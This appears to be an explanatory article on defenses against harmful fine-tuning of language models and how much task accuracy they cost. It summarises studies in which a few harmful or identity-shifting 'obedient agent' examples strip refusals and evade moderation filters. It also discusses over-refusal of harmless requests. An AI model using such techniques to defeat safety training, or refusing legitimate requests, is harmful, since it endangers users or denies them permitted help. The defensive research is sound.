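# What defenses against harmful fine-tuning cost in task accuracy

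## How the cost of a defense is measured

Before releasing a language model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, a step called safety alignment. Customers often train the model further on their own examples, so that it sorts their support tickets or writes in their house style. This second round of training, called fine-tuning, can remove the refusals. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning, whether the customer slipped harmful examples into the data or uploaded nothing objectionable. They have proposed many defenses and claim that most of them barely affect the customer's task. Checking such a claim requires measuring how much task accuracy the defense removes, and the result depends a good deal on which two accuracy figures are compared.

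### Fine-tuning as a service

The customer of a fine-tuning service supplies data and never handles the model's weights. In OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of prompts with the desired responses, starts a training job, receives the new model's identifier and tests the model on examples held back from training. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Customers can still use other services, such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, which fine-tunes open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download). Thinking Machines added a model of its own in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

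During fine-tuning, the provider adjusts the weights to make the uploaded responses more probable, by minimizing the sum of −log P(response | prompt) over all examples. No term in that sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests.

Providers typically do not retrain the whole model for each customer but train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, as Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla explain in *SafeTuneBed* (2025). A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Take one matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the size of the attention matrices in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model of 2023 that appears in many of these tests. It holds about 16.8 million numbers. The provider freezes W and sets beside it two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), whose product has the same shape as W. Up to a fixed scaling factor, the layer then computes

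Wx + BAx

where it used to compute Wx. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before, and each training step changes only A and B. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the original matrix. The inner dimension, here 8, is the adapter's rank. When training ends, the provider can add BA to W for good or load the adapter only when that customer sends a request.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

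Fine-tuning on very little data can make an aligned model comply with harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The share of answers rated 5 rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had already aligned, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

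Providers can screen fine-tuning data for harmful content. Microsoft, for example, fails a training job when its filters find content above a set level of severity, and it tests the finished model before deployment. But Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations with no harmful content, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these conversations. After ten training passes over them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst rating to 87.3% of the harmful instructions.

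Fine-tuning on ordinary data also damages alignment, though less. A single pass over Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, raised the share of worst-rated answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmfulness in newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, after fine-tuning on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions. Narrow tasks seem to do less damage. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that clean data from their classification and arithmetic tasks did not efficiently break alignment.

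The customer will probably not notice any of this, because the task score barely moves. When Huang, Hu and Liu fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B without any defense to classify film reviews, its accuracy was 94.2% on clean data and 94.2% again when a fifth of the data was harmful. Over the same range, the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts went from 48.6% to 60.0%. (It starts so high partly because they aligned a raw model themselves and did not use Meta's chat version.)

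### Where a defense can act

An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training before any customer fine-tunes the model. A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the data, the loss or the update rule during the customer's fine-tuning. A post-hoc defense repairs the weights afterward.

Defenses at every stage have the same two goals, which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) call resistance and stability in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. Resistance means that the model stays safe after enough fine-tuning steps on the customer's data, and stability means that it does the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defense. The cost of a defense is how far the model falls short of stability.

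### The standard test

A typical experiment simulates one customer fine-tuning a model. The researcher takes n training examples, often 1,000, and makes a fraction p of them harmful. This fraction is called the harmful ratio. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the file holds 900 examples of the task and 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The researcher fine-tunes the model on this file once with the defense and once without it, as an undefended baseline. Both models then answer held-out questions from the task, which gives the task accuracy (many papers write "fine-tune accuracy", or FA). They also answer harmful prompts that neither has seen, which gives a safety score.

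The Vaccine experiments used p = 0.1 and n = 1,000 by default, with more data for arithmetic, and 500 test questions for each score on the tasks below. Later work has kept this general setup but used larger test sets. *Surgery* (2026) uses the same p and n but trains all the weights instead of an adapter. *Antibody* (2026) sets p at 0.2 and averages results over three training runs. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), ratios from 1% to 9% produce high rates of compliance with harmful prompts under ordinary fine-tuning, so a 10% ratio is not especially low. The harmful examples usually come from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts with safe and unsafe answers. A careful design splits this collection, as *Safety Anchor* (2026) does, so that the attack, the defense and the final test share no examples, because a test proves little if the defense has already seen the attacker's data.

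Three safety scores recur, on scales that do not convert into one another:

- The harmful score (HS) is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier judges unsafe.
- The harmfulness rating is a judge model's average rating from 1 to 5, as in the GPT-3.5 experiments above.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse. Researchers often count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so a rambling non-answer counts as a successful attack.

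A fourth scale, from the StrongREJECT judge, runs from 0 to 1 and has become common in newer work.

The tasks differ considerably in difficulty, although the table labels every score "accuracy". In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In AG News, it assigns a news item to one of four topics. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, scored only on the final number. The table gives rounded results for Llama-2-7B from the Vaccine experiments. The "before" column comes from a model aligned with the Vaccine defense, so it is only a rough guide to an ordinary aligned model's starting accuracy.

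| Task | Expected from guessing | Before fine-tuning | After undefended fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50% | 18% | 94% |
| AG News (topic) | 25% | 29% | 89% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | near 0% | 2% | 23% |

A score of 18% on SST-2, where each question has two possible answers, is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. This is probably because the scoring program compares strings and gives no credit when a model replies with a sentence instead of the expected word. If so, much of what fine-tuning teaches on SST-2 is how to phrase the answer, and a defense can leave that intact while hindering the learning of anything harder. GSM8K is a more demanding test for a model of this size and leaves plenty of room for accuracy to improve or fall short.

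A fourth common task is summarizing dialogues, usually from a dataset called SAMSum. A dialogue can be summarized correctly in more than one way, but the usual measure, ROUGE-1, scores how much the words of the model's summary overlap with those of a human-written one, so a good summary that uses different words loses points. Even good summaries are therefore unlikely to score near 100, and a one-point drop does not mean that one summary in a hundred went wrong.

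### Accuracy cost and share of gain retained

Let S be the task accuracy before fine-tuning, U the accuracy of the undefended baseline and D the accuracy of the defended model. Then

accuracy cost = U − D

share of gain retained = (D − S) / (U − S)

The accuracy cost is measured in percentage points, and the share of gain retained compares it with the improvement from fine-tuning without the defense. Suppose a defense lowers accuracy by five points on each of two tasks with starting and final scores like those in the table. On sentiment, with S = 18, U = 94 and D = 89, the customer keeps 71 of 76 points of improvement, or 93%. On arithmetic, with S = 2, U = 23 and D = 18, the customer keeps 16 of 21, or 76%. The share is unreliable when the model could already do the task nearly as well before fine-tuning, because U − S is then so small that one or two test questions can change the ratio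 greatly.

In both formulas, U comes from an undefended model fine-tuned on the same data as the defended one. Papers also use other reference points, which measure different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 2% on an arithmetic task before fine-tuning, 25% after undefended fine-tuning on 1,000 clean arithmetic problems, 23% after undefended fine-tuning on a mixture of 900 such problems and 100 harmful examples, and 22% after fine-tuning on that mixture with a defense. The defense lowers accuracy by one point relative to the undefended model trained on the same mixture. Relative to the model trained on clean data, the loss is three points, but two of those come from the mixture, which has fewer arithmetic problems. Relative to the model before fine-tuning, accuracy rises by 20 points.

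That last comparison can make almost any defense appear to preserve task accuracy. A defense that blocked all learning would leave the model at 2%, with no "degradation" from where it began. The comparison does establish that some learning took place. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), for instance, reports a loss on held-out task responses of 1.52 to 1.56 with some layers frozen, against 1.942 for the clean model, where lower is better. Measuring how much freezing those layers reduces task performance requires a comparison with a run in which nothing was frozen. An alignment-stage defense may also lower S itself. Measuring the gain from that lowered start would count the recovery of accuracy the defense had removed as part of the gain, so S should come from the ordinarily aligned model.

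Most customers presumably upload clean data, so the accuracy they lose to a defense is U − D at p = 0, with both models fine-tuned on clean data. This loss can differ from the loss on a mixture. For example, Vaccine scores 1.6 points below its undefended baseline on clean sentiment data but 0.8 points above it at p = 0.2.

The undefended baseline must also be well trained. Otherwise, U is low and the defense appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer* recommends a learning rate (the size of each update) about ten times larger for adapters than for full fine-tuning. Huang, Hu and Liu trained their adapters at 0.00001, half the rate that Qi and colleagues used to fine-tune all of Llama-2's weights on Alpaca, and compensated with 20 to 50 passes over the data. The survey gives two reasons for the low rate: it is high enough to learn the sentiment task, and it keeps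 the harmful score from rising much. It is less clear whether it is high enough for arithmetic, and a customer who wanted the best arithmetic model might well choose another rate.

### General capability and over-refusal

Some papers report a benchmark such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) or MT-Bench (open-ended conversations rated by a judge model) and label the result "utility". These benchmarks measure general capability, so they can show that a defense has damaged the model as a whole. They don't show how much the defense reduces accuracy on the customer's task, because a model that learned nothing from the customer's data would still score well. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tracks the average of four multiple-choice tests, which is a sensible check for general damage but has the same limitation.

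Safety scores and task accuracy can both miss over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. The harmful score and the attack success rate both improve when a model refuses more, even if the refusals are unjustified. An SST-2 test will not expose the problem, because film reviews seldom look dangerous. A defense can therefore achieve a low harmful score with almost no loss of accuracy and still frustrate the customer's own users. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports refusal, unsafe answers, over-refusal and task loss in separate columns, which is the right way to do it.

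### Sampling error

Many reported costs are one or two points, and with 500 test questions that is close to nothing. If two models answer independent samples of n questions and get fractions a₁ and a₂ right, the 95% margin on the gap between them is

1.96 × √[ a₁(1 − a₁)/n + a₂(1 − a₂)/n ]

For 94% against 92% with n = 500, the two products are 0.0564 and 0.0736. Their sum divided by 500 is 0.00026, the square root is 0.0161, and the margin is 3.2 points. The data are compatible with a true cost anywhere from about 5 points down to −1, a small benefit. For 23% against 22% the margin is 5.2 points, because scores nearer the middle of the scale vary more. Doubling the sample to 1,000 questions only brings these margins down to 2.2 and 3.7. To measure a gap on GSM8K to within one point this way, one would need about 13,400 questions, and its test set has 1,319. Safety scores obey the same formula: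 near 50%, with 500 prompts, the margin is 6.2 points. (ROUGE needs a different one, since a summary is not simply right or wrong.)

There is a cheap improvement, which is to give both models the same questions. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then contribute nothing to the gap. What counts is the fraction b that only the baseline answers correctly and the fraction c that only the defended model answers correctly. The gap is b − c, and its margin is

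1.96 × √[ (b + c − (b − c)²)/n ]

Suppose the models at 94% and 92% disagree on only 4% of the questions, with only the first model right on 3% (b) and only the second right on 1% (c). The margin of error then falls from 3.2 points to 1.7, making the two-point drop in accuracy distinguishable from zero. If the two models' mistakes were independent, b and c would be about 7.5% and 5.5%, and the margin would again be 3.2 points. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two accuracies alone, so papers should report b and c or release the individual answers.

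Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data, with the examples in a different random order, gives different results, and the margins above do not account for this. The size of the difference depends on the measure. Across three runs of one setup in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the refusal rate ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, while the task loss stayed between 1.52 and 1.56. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, comparing one run with another adds two squared points of variance. The 3.2-point margin becomes 4.2, and the 1.7-point margin from shared questions becomes 3.3, so the two-point drop in accuracy is again within the margin of error. Reducing this part of the error requires more training runs, because adding test questions does not affect it.

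*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports that, with ten harmful prompts and one run per defense, the difference between refusal rates of 50% and 20% was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no undefended baseline and no task score, so its results cannot be used to measure the defenses' effect on task accuracy.

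## Authors' own tests of defenses added during safety training

A provider that adds a defense during safety training does the extra work once and then uses the same weights for every customer. But it has to do that work before customers upload their data, so it doesn't know the task, the number of examples or the share that are harmful. A customer with clean film reviews therefore gets the same hardened model as a customer whose file is one-tenth harmful.

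### How Vaccine works

Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine, one of the earliest of these defenses, after comparing a model's hidden embeddings (the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next) before and after fine-tuning. They ran the same safety examples through both versions and found that the embeddings had moved further when the customer's data contained more harmful examples. They conjectured that this drift breaks the alignment, because a shifted embedding may no longer carry the right information about the prompt.

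Their remedy is to train the model to answer safely even while something shifts its embeddings. The provider has N safety examples, each a harmful prompt xᵢ with a safe answer yᵢ. It adds a shift ε_l to the output of every layer l and solves

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε)

Here w stands for the model's weights, ε for the combined shifts at all layers, and L for the loss on the safe answer under those shifts. The inner maximum finds the shifts of total size at most ρ that most damage the safe answers. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe answers despite those shifts.

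Finding the exact worst shift would be expensive, so Huang and colleagues treat the loss as a linear function of the shift. The worst shift of size ρ then points along the gradient:

ε_l = ρ × g_l / √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_L‖²)

where g_l is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to the embedding at layer l, and the sum runs over all L layers. Suppose a model had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, and ρ were 2. The square root is 5, so the shifts have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, which combine to a total length of 2. The more sensitive layer gets the larger shift.

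Each training step therefore takes two passes. In the first, the provider runs a batch of safety examples through the model and computes the gradients g_l. In the second, it runs the same batch with the shifts added and updates the weights. This roughly doubles the time per step during safety training, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama-2-7B, but doesn't slow later training. The objective contains no term for the customer's task, so only an experiment can show how the defense affects accuracy on that task.

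### Vaccine's accuracy and harmful scores

On Llama-2-7B, accuracy after fine-tuning was lower with Vaccine than with ordinary safety training on SST-2 (93.0% versus 94.8%) and GSM8K (22.4% versus 23.4%). Accuracy on AG News was 89.2% with both. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model scores responses to open-ended instructions, the score was higher with Vaccine (44.23% versus 43.14%). With 500 test questions per task (200 for AlpacaEval), all these differences are within the margin of error for independent samples.

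The small loss of accuracy is less impressive because the defense improved safety only modestly. The harmful score fell from 52.8 to 42.8 on SST-2 and from 68.4 to 65.0 on GSM8K, so the defended model still answered about two of every three harmful prompts unsafely after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

Huang and colleagues give a default harmful ratio of p = 0.1, but these SST-2 accuracies match their results at p = 0.05. At p = 0.1, they report 94.4% without Vaccine and 93.8% with it, a drop of 0.6 points instead of 1.8. The results for the other three tasks could come from either ratio.

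Vaccine's effect on GSM8K accuracy is even less certain, because it depends on how the provider arranges its adapters. Huang and colleagues normally merge the adapter from safety training into the model and train a new one for the customer. In a second comparison with this arrangement, Vaccine lowered accuracy from 23.2% to 20.2%. When they instead trained a single adapter through both stages, accuracy was 18.6% without Vaccine and 21.6% with it. The margin of error is about 5 points, so both differences may be noise. Still, a provider that wanted the best arithmetic model would choose separate adapters without Vaccine, which scored higher than either Vaccine version.

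On clean SST-2 data, Vaccine lowers accuracy from 94.2% to 92.6% and the harmful score from 48.6 to 42.4. The accuracy loss is gone by p = 0.2, where p is the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, but the reduction in harmful score also shrinks, from 9.8 points at p = 0.05 to 3.4 at p = 0.2. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on harmful data erases the side effects of Vaccine's perturbation. If that is right, the accuracy loss disappears at high values of p because the defense has largely stopped working, and the customers who lose accuracy are those who uploaded clean or nearly clean data. The amount of data also seems to matter. At p = 0.05, the loss was 2.2 points with 500 examples and 0.6 with 2,500.

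### Increasing the strength of Vaccine

The limit ρ controls how large a shift the model must withstand. Huang and colleagues varied it on SST-2:

| Perturbation limit ρ | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6% |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0% |

Neither score changes much up to ρ = 1. Between the weakest setting and ρ = 5, the harmful score falls by 8.2 points and accuracy by 1.6. Raising ρ from 5 to 10 lowers the harmful score by only 2 more points and accuracy by another 3.8. At least on this task, then, later reductions in the harmful score sacrifice much more accuracy per point than earlier ones. The full drop in accuracy, from 94.4% to 89.0%, is well outside the margin of error (3.4 points), but the last 2-point improvement in the harmful score is well inside its margin.

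The loss on the safety examples helps explain the pattern. At the start of fine-tuning, it was 0.0040 for ρ = 0.01 and 0.0077 for ρ = 10, so the strongly perturbed model had learned its safety training slightly less well. But it forgot much less during fine-tuning. Its loss had risen only to 0.0089 by the end, while the weakly perturbed model's had risen to 0.0437.

A sweep of ρ on GSM8K would have been more informative than the one on SST-2, where the defense removes less of the improvement from fine-tuning. Assuming the same rough starting scores as before, the customer keeps about 93% of the improvement on SST-2 even at ρ = 10, whereas the 3-point drop on GSM8K leaves about 86%.

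Huang and colleagues also replaced the calculated shift with random noise. Noise with a variance of 0.01 gave a harmful score of 53.6 and an accuracy of 69.6%, compared with 49.0 and 93.6% for the calculated shift at ρ = 2. This is good evidence that the direction of the shift matters, and that shifting the model in a random direction mostly lowers the customer's accuracy. Noise with a variance of 1 cut the harmful score to 16.6, far lower than Vaccine ever did. But a model that can barely do anything will also give few harmful answers, and this one's accuracy was 46.6% on a task with two possible answers.

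### Perturbing only some layers

Vaccine perturbs every layer, including layers that may have little to do with safety. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found this counterproductive. When they perturbed only about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the harmful score after fine-tuning was 14.6, compared with 23.75 when they perturbed all 32.

In their version, T-Vaccine, the provider runs some harmful examples through the model and measures the length s_l of the gradient at each layer l. T-Vaccine then draws layers at random, giving layer l a probability of s_l divided by the sum of the gradient lengths over all layers. At each step it perturbs and trains only the drawn layers, eight by default, and freezes the rest. Freezing reduces the memory needed for safety training from 34.3 to 23.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

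T-Vaccine protects much better than Vaccine did in its original results. On GSM8K at p = 0.1, the harmful score fell from 69.7 to 18.0, while accuracy fell from 17.6% to 14.0%. On SST-2, the harmful score fell from 30.9 to 15.0 and accuracy from 95.0% to 92.4%.

Liu and colleagues say that T-Vaccine keeps fine-tuning accuracy at the same level as other defenses. Averaged over five harmful ratios on SST-2, T-Vaccine scored 91.96% and their own run of Vaccine scored 91.56%. Ordinary safety training scored 94.44%, about 2.5 points higher than T-Vaccine. With clean data the gap was 2.8 points. Any one of these gaps could be noise, but that is less likely because T-Vaccine scored lower than ordinary safety training at all five ratios and on all three tasks. However, the five ratios are not fully independent tests, since they probably all start from the same aligned model.

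The loss in accuracy also varies between models. In Liu and colleagues' tests of four models on SST-2, it was 4.2 points for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest, and 0.2 for Qwen2-7B. Qwen2-7B's harmful score was already 2.6 without any defense, so a defense could lower it only slightly.

### Booster

Vaccine uses only harmful prompts with safe answers. A provider can also collect harmful prompts with *harmful* answers and use them to rehearse the attack. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, do this with a single simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. The provider minimizes

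f(w) + λ × [ h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

where f is the ordinary safety loss, h is the loss on the harmful answers, and α is the length of the simulated step. The bracket is the amount by which one harmful step would reduce the harmful loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harmful loss is 3.0 and a simulated step brings it down to 2.6. The bracket is 0.4, and with the default λ = 5 the penalty is 2.0. If training changes the weights so that the same step only reaches 2.9, the penalty falls to 0.5. The model then learns more slowly from each harmful example in the customer's data.

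The exact gradient of the bracketed term involves second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues drop them and use ∇h at the current weights minus ∇h at the weights after the simulated step. Each update then needs three gradients, including the safety gradient, and safety training takes 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

On SST-2 at p = 0.1, Booster lowered Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 33.7 to 8.3, and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.2%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 17.1%. Results were less favorable on AlpacaEval, where accuracy fell by half a point and the harmful score fell only from 40.7 to 36.7. For Gemma-2-9B on SST-2, Booster lowered the harmful score from 64.3 to 11.2 and accuracy by 0.8 points.

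Setting Booster's penalty (λ) too high harms safety before it harms accuracy. At λ = 100, accuracy on SST-2 was a normal 93.6%, but the harmful score was 77.2, much worse than with no defense, so a provider who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. Huang and colleagues think such a large penalty probably keeps the model from learning its safety training properly.

Protection also weakens as the customer adds data. At p = 0.1, Booster's harmful score was 3.8 with 500 examples and 50.9 with 2,500, still below the undefended score of 75.3. *Booster* calls the rise in harmful score at higher harmful ratios a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), also notes diminishing returns at high ratios and suggests that these defenses may share a limit.

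### Why a defended model can beat the baseline

With clean SST-2 data, Booster scored 92.9% and the undefended baseline scored 81.5%. This 11-point improvement is far outside the margin of error, which is strange because nothing in Booster's objective should make a model better at classifying film reviews.

The baseline in Huang and colleagues' tests is ordinary safety training, with 20 passes over 5,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. They conjecture that the model overfits and learns to refuse harmless questions too. The customer's fine-tuning would then have to undo this habit before the model could do the task, and with little data it wouldn't fully succeed. Booster's penalty keeps the model from concentrating entirely on the safety loss, which would leave fine-tuning less to undo.

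The baselines in the other experiments support this explanation. On the same task with clean data, Llama-2-7B after ordinary safety training scored 94.2% in both the Vaccine and T-Vaccine experiments, slightly above Booster's 92.9%. The experiments differ in their safety data, adapter size and test questions, so comparing these scores doesn't measure how much accuracy Booster loses, but it suggests a provider could recover most of the 11 points by training the baseline better.

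Ordinary safety training can itself reduce task accuracy, and the usual definition of a defense's accuracy loss leaves this out. In the Vaccine experiments, a Llama-2-7B without any safety training reached 27.8% on GSM8K after fine-tuning. Ordinary safety training lowered this by 4.4 points to 23.4%, and Vaccine lowered it by one more point to 22.4%. On AlpacaEval the order was reversed, and the model without safety training scored lowest. A defended model can therefore score above its safety-trained baseline and still be worse at arithmetic than a model with different safety training might be. Checking this would require comparing the defended model with the best baseline the provider can build, for example by stopping safety training earlier or mixing in ordinary conversations.

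### Antibody

*Antibody* combines a variant of Booster with a change to the customer's fine-tuning. During safety training, the provider penalizes how much a small step could reduce the harmful loss, as in Booster. Booster multiplies this penalty by a fixed λ, while Antibody recalculates λ at every step and sets it to zero when the ordinary safety update already reduces the penalty enough. The two updates are otherwise the same.

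During fine-tuning, the provider gives each of the customer's examples a weight. For an example with prompt x and answer y, it computes

r = log [ P(y | x) / P(refusal | x) ]

which is high when the model finds the customer's answer more likely than a stock refusal. It then divides the weights within each batch in proportion to exp(r/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Take a batch of two examples with τ = 1, an arithmetic problem with r = 2 and a harmful request with r = −1. The arithmetic problem gets 95% of the weight and the harmful request 5%. The model's own inclination to refuse thus serves as a filter on the data.

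This filter can only work while the model still tends to refuse harmful requests, and harmful fine-tuning weakens that tendency. In Antibody's third component, the provider therefore simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and trains the model to refuse even after it.

In its reported tests, Antibody protected the model almost completely and also improved accuracy on the customer's task. The main test used GSM8K with 20% harmful data. Antibody cut Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 23.9 to 1.2 and raised its accuracy from 10.9% to 15.1%. With clean data, accuracy rose from 12.2% to 15.8%. Results were similar on stronger models, with Qwen-2-7B's accuracy rising from 64.7% to 67.3% and its harmful score at 0.6.

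Adding the components one at a time gives a less flattering picture of the reweighting:

| Components (Llama-2-7B, GSM8K, p = 0.2) | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9 | 10.9% |
| Add the penalty on harmful learning | 13.0 | 16.0% |
| Add the weights during fine-tuning | 4.4 | 13.8% |
| Add refusal after a simulated harmful step | 1.2 | 15.1% |

The whole improvement in accuracy comes from the change to safety training. Adding the weights lowers accuracy by 2.2 points, presumably because they also reduce what the model learns from some harmless problems. The last component restores about half of that. The full defense is 4.2 points more accurate than ordinary safety training but 0.9 points less accurate than its first component alone. Booster, which does not change the customer's fine-tuning, was also about a point more accurate than Antibody on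 GSM8K, with a harmful score of 9.1.

The baseline is again open to doubt. Liu and colleagues' undefended Llama-2-7B, also trained on 1,000 examples, reached 17.6% on GSM8K, which is higher than any of the four accuracies in the table. Their file was 10% harmful instead of 20% and their training settings were different, so the gap supports no definite conclusion about Antibody. But this model can clearly score higher than 10.9% after training on a file of that size.

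AlpacaEval was the only one of the four tasks where Antibody was less accurate than the baseline, at 58.1% against 61.4%, and its harmful score was still 24.2. The test had 105 questions and a single training run, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly 13 points and the true difference could easily be zero. Still, open-ended instructions are probably harder than arithmetic for such a filter, because they look more like requests a model has learned to refuse.

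### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine shifts the embeddings and Booster shifts the weights, so a provider can use both. Huang and colleagues tested the combination in *Booster*, using only 500 safety examples and averaging over five sizes of customer file. Adding Vaccine to Booster lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 94.1% to 93.4%. It also lowered the harmful score from 45.1 to 41.2, which leaves most of the harmful behavior in place.

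*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines Vaccine and Booster in a single training step. The provider computes the safety gradient with Vaccine's shifts applied, then adds Booster's difference between the two harmful gradients. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, the combined model had the lowest score from OpenAI's moderation tool, at 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone. Booster alone preserved more refusals, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers retrained the combined model with the same settings, its refusal rate rose from 20% to 40%. This experiment has no task score, so the only evidence on accuracy is the 2024 figures.

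### Costs to general capability

Some defenses are meant for open-weight models, which an attacker can fine-tune without a provider watching. Their designers worry a good deal about general capability, since it is easy to make a model that is safe but incapable. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting the weights with noise would resist every attack. The released model must also remain capable and trainable on harmless tasks.

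*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) states the two requirements separately. "Stability" requires the defended model to perform about as well as the original before anyone fine-tunes it. "Trainability" requires it to learn a harmless task about as well as the original, in about as many steps. Trainability is stricter than requiring only a small loss of accuracy, because a model that needed three times as much training to reach full accuracy would fail it. The customer would have to pay for that extra training.

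Their defense, RepNoise, minimizes a loss with three parts:

ℓ = ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

The first part is the loss on harmless text, which the provider wants to keep low. The third is the loss on harmful answers, which has a minus sign because the provider wants to raise it. Rosati and colleagues found that these two parts alone gave little protection against stronger attacks, because the information needed for harmful answers was still in the model. The second part addresses this by pushing the embeddings of harmful text toward random noise in every layer.

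Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7b-Chat by fine-tuning the model on only harmful data, up to 10,000 examples. At the highest learning rate, the average harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) after this attack was 0.73 for the original model and 0.12 for the model with RepNoise. They report that RepNoise does not degrade general capability and that the model can still learn harmless tasks.

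Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, rehearses much longer attacks than Booster does. The provider fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for several steps, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will get less far. The objective is

λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights before the attack. L_TR measures how far the attack succeeded. L_retain combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with the distance between the model's embeddings and those of the model before this training began.

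The choice of L_TR mattered. When the provider maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge, maximizing the model's uncertainty about the next word worked better and eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured capability with MMLU when the aim was to remove knowledge useful for weapons, and with MT-Bench when the aim was to preserve refusals. They report that TAR resisted fine-tuning far more than 12 other safeguards with similar MMLU scores. These scores and the L_retain term measure only the model as released, so they don't show whether TAR also resists fine-tuning on harmless data.

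*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduces SEAM, a method that links harmful and harmless learning so that training the model on harmful data also ruins its general performance. The paper reports that adding SEAM preserves the model's usefulness on benign tasks. The provider needs a set of harmless examples to set up the link, and the experiments used Alpaca.

SEAM is meant to make a model lose capability when an attacker fine-tunes stolen or downloaded weights on harmful data. It's less suitable for a fine-tuning service, where a customer may upload some harmful examples by accident. If SEAM works as intended, the accuracy of that customer's model should fall as the harmful ratio rises, and a test on clean data would not show this. For SEAM, the accuracy loss at p = 0.1 therefore matters at least as much as the loss at p = 0.

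### Reported costs on the customer's task

The table covers the four defenses with figures for the customer's own task. Accuracy losses and changes are in percentage points relative to ordinary safety training, and a negative loss means the defended model was more accurate. Most of the negative losses are for Booster and Antibody, whose baselines may be too weak, so they are better read as "no loss found" than as real improvements.

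| Defense | Model | Task | Harmful ratio | Accuracy cost | Change in harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 0 | 1.6 | −6.2 |
| Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 0.05 | 1.8 | −10.0 |
| Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | AG News | 0.05 or 0.1 | 0.0 | −11.0 |
| Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.05 or 0.1 | 1.0 | −3.4 |
| Vaccine (second comparison) | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.1 | 3.0 | −8.2 |
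| Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | AlpacaEval | 0.05 or 0.1 | −1.1 | −13.8 |
| T-Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| T-Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | −16.0 |
| T-Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | AG News | 0.1 | 2.4 | −24.6 |
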